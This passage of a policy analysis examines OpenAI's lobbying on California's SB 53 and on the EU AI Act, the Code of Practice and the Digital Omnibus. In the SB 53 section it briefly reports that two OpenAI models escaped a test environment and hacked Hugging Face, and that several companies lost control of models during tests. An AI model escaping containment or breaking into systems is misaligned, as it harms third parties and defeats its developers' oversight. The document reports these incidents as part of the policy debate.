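Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also says that the company opposed it, and adds that OpenAI supported it only after Newsom had signed it.

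On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems, and to improve their security throughout development. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though California's law had not required it to.

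The company went further on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Until then OpenAI would support state laws, and it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had declined to endorse before "the recent jump in capabilities". Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

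OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the group wants a national framework that would override state rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the money is Brockman's own, and OpenAI's policy staff do support state bills. The donations are therefore weak evidence of the company's position, though legislators may reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's leaders would rather see the state bills or the super PAC succeed. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, complained that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

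OpenAI says it changed its position because the technology changed. Its models had become better at hacking, and several companies had lost control of models during tests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model until it could add stronger security, and that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. A company that accepts such setbacks has some claim to be taken seriously. But the incidents cannot explain the whole shift. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal framework based on state safety laws, appeared on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had begun to treat SB 53 as a model for Congress.

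The same costs support a less generous explanation. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established firms if the rules came to cover more companies. He thought the rules could be necessary and still give OpenAI an advantage. The Next Web objects that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller one would need a new department. OpenAI also had investors to reassure, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

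Lehane anticipated the objection and warned against "entrenching incumbents". He would apply the federal rules only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. For now this protects startups, as does the revenue threshold in SB 53. But he also wants the federal rules to depend on capability, and Ball points out that a fixed capability threshold covers more models as the technology advances, until it reaches firms that may be unable to comply. Congress could prevent this by raising the threshold over time or adding a test of company size. Lehane proposes neither in his post, although he does ask for obligations in proportion to capabilities and risks.

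## What the adopted AI Act did with OpenAI's requests

The adopted law matches two of the five requests in OpenAI's White Paper and part of a third. It has no exemption for safety updates, and it no longer includes Article 4c, the provision OpenAI most wanted to rewrite. The table compares the requests with three official texts: the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which went to ministers for approval on 6 December 2022; Parliament's text of June 2023; and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the law as adopted.

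| OpenAI's request | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted law, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the exemption for providers that ban high-risk uses but expect some misuse | Article 4c(2) still ends the exemption if the provider has reason to expect misuse | No Article 4c; Article 28b creates duties for foundation models | No Article 4c; Article 25 puts high-risk duties on the company that turns a general system to a high-risk use | Overtaken |
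| Keep generative AI off the high-risk list and rely on disclosure | No entry in Annex III | No entry in Annex III | No entry in Annex III; Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated content | Met |
| Exempt safety updates from a new conformity assessment | Article 3(23) exempts only certain changes planned in advance | Article 3(23) exempts changes planned in the initial risk assessment | Articles 3(23) and 43(4) exempt changes planned in the initial conformity assessment | Refused |
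| Narrow the entries on education and employment | Somewhat narrower entries; Article 6(3) exempts "purely accessory" output | Broad entries, but only for systems that pose a significant risk | Somewhat narrower entries; Article 6(3) exempts minor and preparatory tasks | Partly met |
| Let the Commission remove uses from Annex III | Article 7(3) allows it on two conditions | Allows it if the grounds for listing a use no longer apply | Article 7(3) allows it on the Council's two conditions | Met |

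### How the final wording compares

The Council kept the clause on expected misuse but softened the duties attached to it. Under its December text, the high-risk requirements would have applied to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the member states' supervision. The Commission would have had 18 months to do this. OpenAI had not asked for this arrangement, and Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, rejected it because it left such a central question to officials.

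In the adopted law, EU lawmakers dropped the idea that a general-purpose system should carry high-risk duties because someone might misuse it. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must give that company information and technical access, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

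This last exception is more generous than the one OpenAI drafted. Under its own draft, OpenAI would have had to review possible misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it, whereas Article 25 requires only a clear statement. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, had warned against such rules during the negotiations, giving the Council's Article 4c as an example. It wanted the law to stop providers from using contract terms to "unilaterally exclude all responsibility". But the exception in Article 25 releases a provider from less than Article 4c did, because without it the provider would owe only cooperation, not the high-risk duties themselves.

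The Act took the approach OpenAI wanted on generative AI but made it stricter. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it. OpenAI had suggested a private way to confirm what its system had made as an alternative, which would not meet this requirement. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

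The rule on updates could still delay a safety fix. Suppose an employer's screening program includes a filter for offensive language, and the provider explained in its first conformity assessment how it would keep the filter up to date. Routine updates then need no new assessment. But if an unexpected problem calls for a redesign that affects the program's compliance with the Act, the provider must assess the program again, even if the redesign clearly makes it safer. OpenAI's amendment would have let the provider release the fix before the new assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including employment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which makes the requirement less burdensome.

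The adopted law's high-risk categories for education and employment leave out both uses that OpenAI wanted to protect, which were helping someone write a job description and suggesting exam questions. The draft that OpenAI criticised covered "advertising vacancies", but the adopted entry refers to placing targeted job advertisements, which doesn't include writing the description. The education entry covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which a program that suggests exam questions does not do. If there were still doubt about either use, Article 6(3) would probably exempt it as a preparatory task.

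Lawmakers did not adopt OpenAI's proposal to limit the employment entry to systems that "make decisions" about a person's suitability. The adopted entry still covers recruitment and selection in general, including analysing applications and evaluating candidates. A program that scores applicants for a human recruiter is therefore high-risk. Its maker cannot claim the Article 6(3) exemption by arguing that the recruiter makes the decision, because the exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people. Lawmakers also added entries that were in neither the Commission's proposal nor OpenAI's redraft, such as one for software that monitors tests for cheating.

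Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council can each block a removal. OpenAI had asked for a procedure with little friction, but the two conditions and the possible veto make removal somewhat harder.

### The new duties on general-purpose models

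Lawmakers moved the high-risk duties away from the makers of general-purpose AI but gave those makers other duties that the White Paper had not proposed. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models before anyone built them into a system, whereas the Council's rules applied to the systems. The adopted law regulates the models directly, as Parliament wanted.

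Article 53 applies to nearly every general-purpose model. The provider must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models need not supply either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

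Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. GPT-3, the model at the centre of the White Paper, took about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the threshold. Under Article 52, a provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

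Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other security threats.

At the end, the negotiators made this scheme stricter in one respect and looser in another. The November note set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the adopted figure. GPT-4 would not have reached it, although a model could also have qualified by having 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The note would have required providers to evaluate all general-purpose models, but the adopted law requires this only for those with systemic risk.

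The adopted rules are much lighter for a model like GPT-3 than the regime OpenAI resisted. A model below the threshold needs no risk management system, human oversight, conformity assessment or check of its training data for bias. But its provider must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, which the high-risk rules did not require and OpenAI had not offered in the White Paper.

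The comparison is closer for a model like GPT-4. Its provider still needs no conformity assessment but must look for dangers that a list of uses would not cover, such as the model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The maximum fine in both regimes is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A company can also have more than one role in the supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the providers of foundation models from the companies that fine-tune, integrate or deploy them. OpenAI provides a model when it sells access to GPT-4, and an AI system when it offers ChatGPT to the public. If it marketed a version of ChatGPT for grading exams, it would also have to meet the high-risk duties for that product.

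### Whether OpenAI's lobbying caused the changes

OpenAI sent the White Paper to officials of the Commission and the Council, but the matches Perrigo found were in Parliament's text. OpenAI also met members of Parliament in 2023, so it had other ways to make its case there. Changes are easier to trace in the Council's successive drafts, which show little sign that the White Paper had any effect.

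OpenAI cannot be credited with the power to remove high-risk uses, because the Czech presidency had already proposed it when OpenAI endorsed it. The exemption for "purely accessory" output was in a draft that governments discussed on 22 September, the month in which OpenAI sent its comments, so the White Paper could have had three weeks at most to influence it. The clause on expected misuse is stronger evidence against OpenAI's influence, because the Council kept it despite having OpenAI's objection and a replacement text. The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text*, dated 19 October, does not mention Article 4c in its list of changes, and the December version contains neither "periodic assessments" nor "reasonable mitigation measures", the phrases OpenAI had proposed.

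Microsoft, Google and the US government, among others, were asking for similar or greater relief. On 27 September 2022, ten trade associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. BSA (2022), the software industry group that led the statement, warned of "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and of harm to open-source development. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, objected that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. OpenAI's position was milder. It accepted that the Act should cover general-purpose AI and argued about the terms of an exemption.

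ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then changed the debate. The service had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and Gstrein and colleagues describe Parliament's June text as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. This helps explain why Parliament wrote separate rules for foundation models. Whatever OpenAI thought, a legislator who wanted to regulate ChatGPT might reasonably have preferred rules designed for such models to a list of uses designed for other software. The effect on how strict the law became is harder to judge, because alarm about ChatGPT also gave lawmakers a reason to add duties.

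Industry groups kept lobbying during the final negotiations. On 29 September 2023, around fifteen associations asked the negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and spare general-purpose systems from strict requirements (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023). The associations said they represented users of AI as well as developers (DOT Europe, *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*, 2023). On 27 November, another group of associations criticised the plans for foundation models (LexisNexis, *Joint industry statement on the EU AI Act*, 2023).

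The most powerful opposition to binding rules on foundation models came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that foundation model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Gstrein and colleagues also name Spain among the countries that challenged Parliament's position. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied against binding rules too. Both hoped to catch up with OpenAI, which gave them their own reason to want looser rules. The three governments lost on the main point, because the law imposes binding duties and fines, but codes of practice became the main way to show compliance.

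High-risk duties for general-purpose systems were still under discussion ten days before the deal. The Council's note of 28 November included an article on systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. Their providers would have had to name those uses and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. According to a footnote, a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses would need a technical way to prevent them, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. The adopted law contains no such article.

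This is the change OpenAI had the most reason to welcome. It came more than a year after the White Paper and five months after TIME's report. OpenAI may have lobbied for it in the last weeks, but the documents TIME obtained end in March 2023, so they cannot show whether it did. By then, the governments and associations that wanted less regulation were at least as well placed as OpenAI to bring it about.

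Better evidence would tie particular words to OpenAI, such as an official pasting the company's text into a draft or citing the White Paper in an email explaining a change. Researchers could also compare every submission on an article with the article's next version, looking for a phrase that only OpenAI had used. The request on safety updates would have suited this test, because OpenAI based it on how it releases its own products, but the exemption it wanted never appeared. Even a close match can mislead, because lawyers constantly reuse similar language. For example, when lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent in 2026, they exempted general providers that have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against foreseeable misuse, in wording that resembles OpenAI's redraft of Article 4c.

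OpenAI may have influenced the Act even though no written record shows it. Officials may have picked up its arguments in conversation, or lawmakers may have been persuaded because many companies made the same argument. In the second case, OpenAI would share the responsibility, but nobody could say how the law would have looked without OpenAI's lobbying.

### The Code of Practice

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Because the law describes the duties in general terms, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all signatories, and the safety and security chapter applies to those whose models pose systemic risk.

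In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, charged that technology companies had weakened the Code through privileged access. Model providers had separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while civil society groups had fewer chances to make their case. The drafts partly support the complaint. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the final Code requires every signatory to examine only four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The drafts do not show who caused the change.

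OpenAI signed the whole Code, as did Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. OpenAI's signature counts against the suggestion that it would reject any binding standard, although by 2025 companies that didn't sign had to prove compliance in some other way. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments, because signatories send their detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

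The AI Office gained its full enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and have the Commission impose fines. In the year before that, the duties already applied to providers, but the Commission could not punish them for a breach.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the Act just before those powers began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

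The delay has reversed the situation OpenAI feared in 2022. OpenAI now has enforceable duties for its models that did not exist then, while a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has no high-risk duties yet. If that software reaches the market before December 2027, it can remain exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

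The amendments also gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark their output and took effect for new systems on 2 August. The later deadline has passed, so the duty now covers ChatGPT. The amendments did not change the definition of a substantial modification, the entries on education and employment, or the conditions for removing high-risk uses. Providers that use the exemption in Article 6(3) must still document their reasoning and register the system, although the registration form is shorter.

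Article 25 became stricter in some ways. If a customer turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider's help must now include, where relevant, technical documentation, a warning about known failures, and access for testing. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. Breaches of these rules can now lead to fines. Lawmakers kept the exception for providers that forbid high-risk uses, and stated that it covers both the duty to cooperate and the duty to hand over documents.

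The paragraph on written agreements does not contain the exception, but a startup that hid a forbidden use from OpenAI could hardly ask it for such an agreement. The startup could still rely on the general information that Article 53 requires OpenAI to give companies building on its models.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems built by the developer of their underlying model, including ChatGPT. The office can inspect a provider's premises and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on providers that obstruct an investigation or ignore an order. OpenAI will therefore deal mainly with one regulator in Brussels for both its models and its products.
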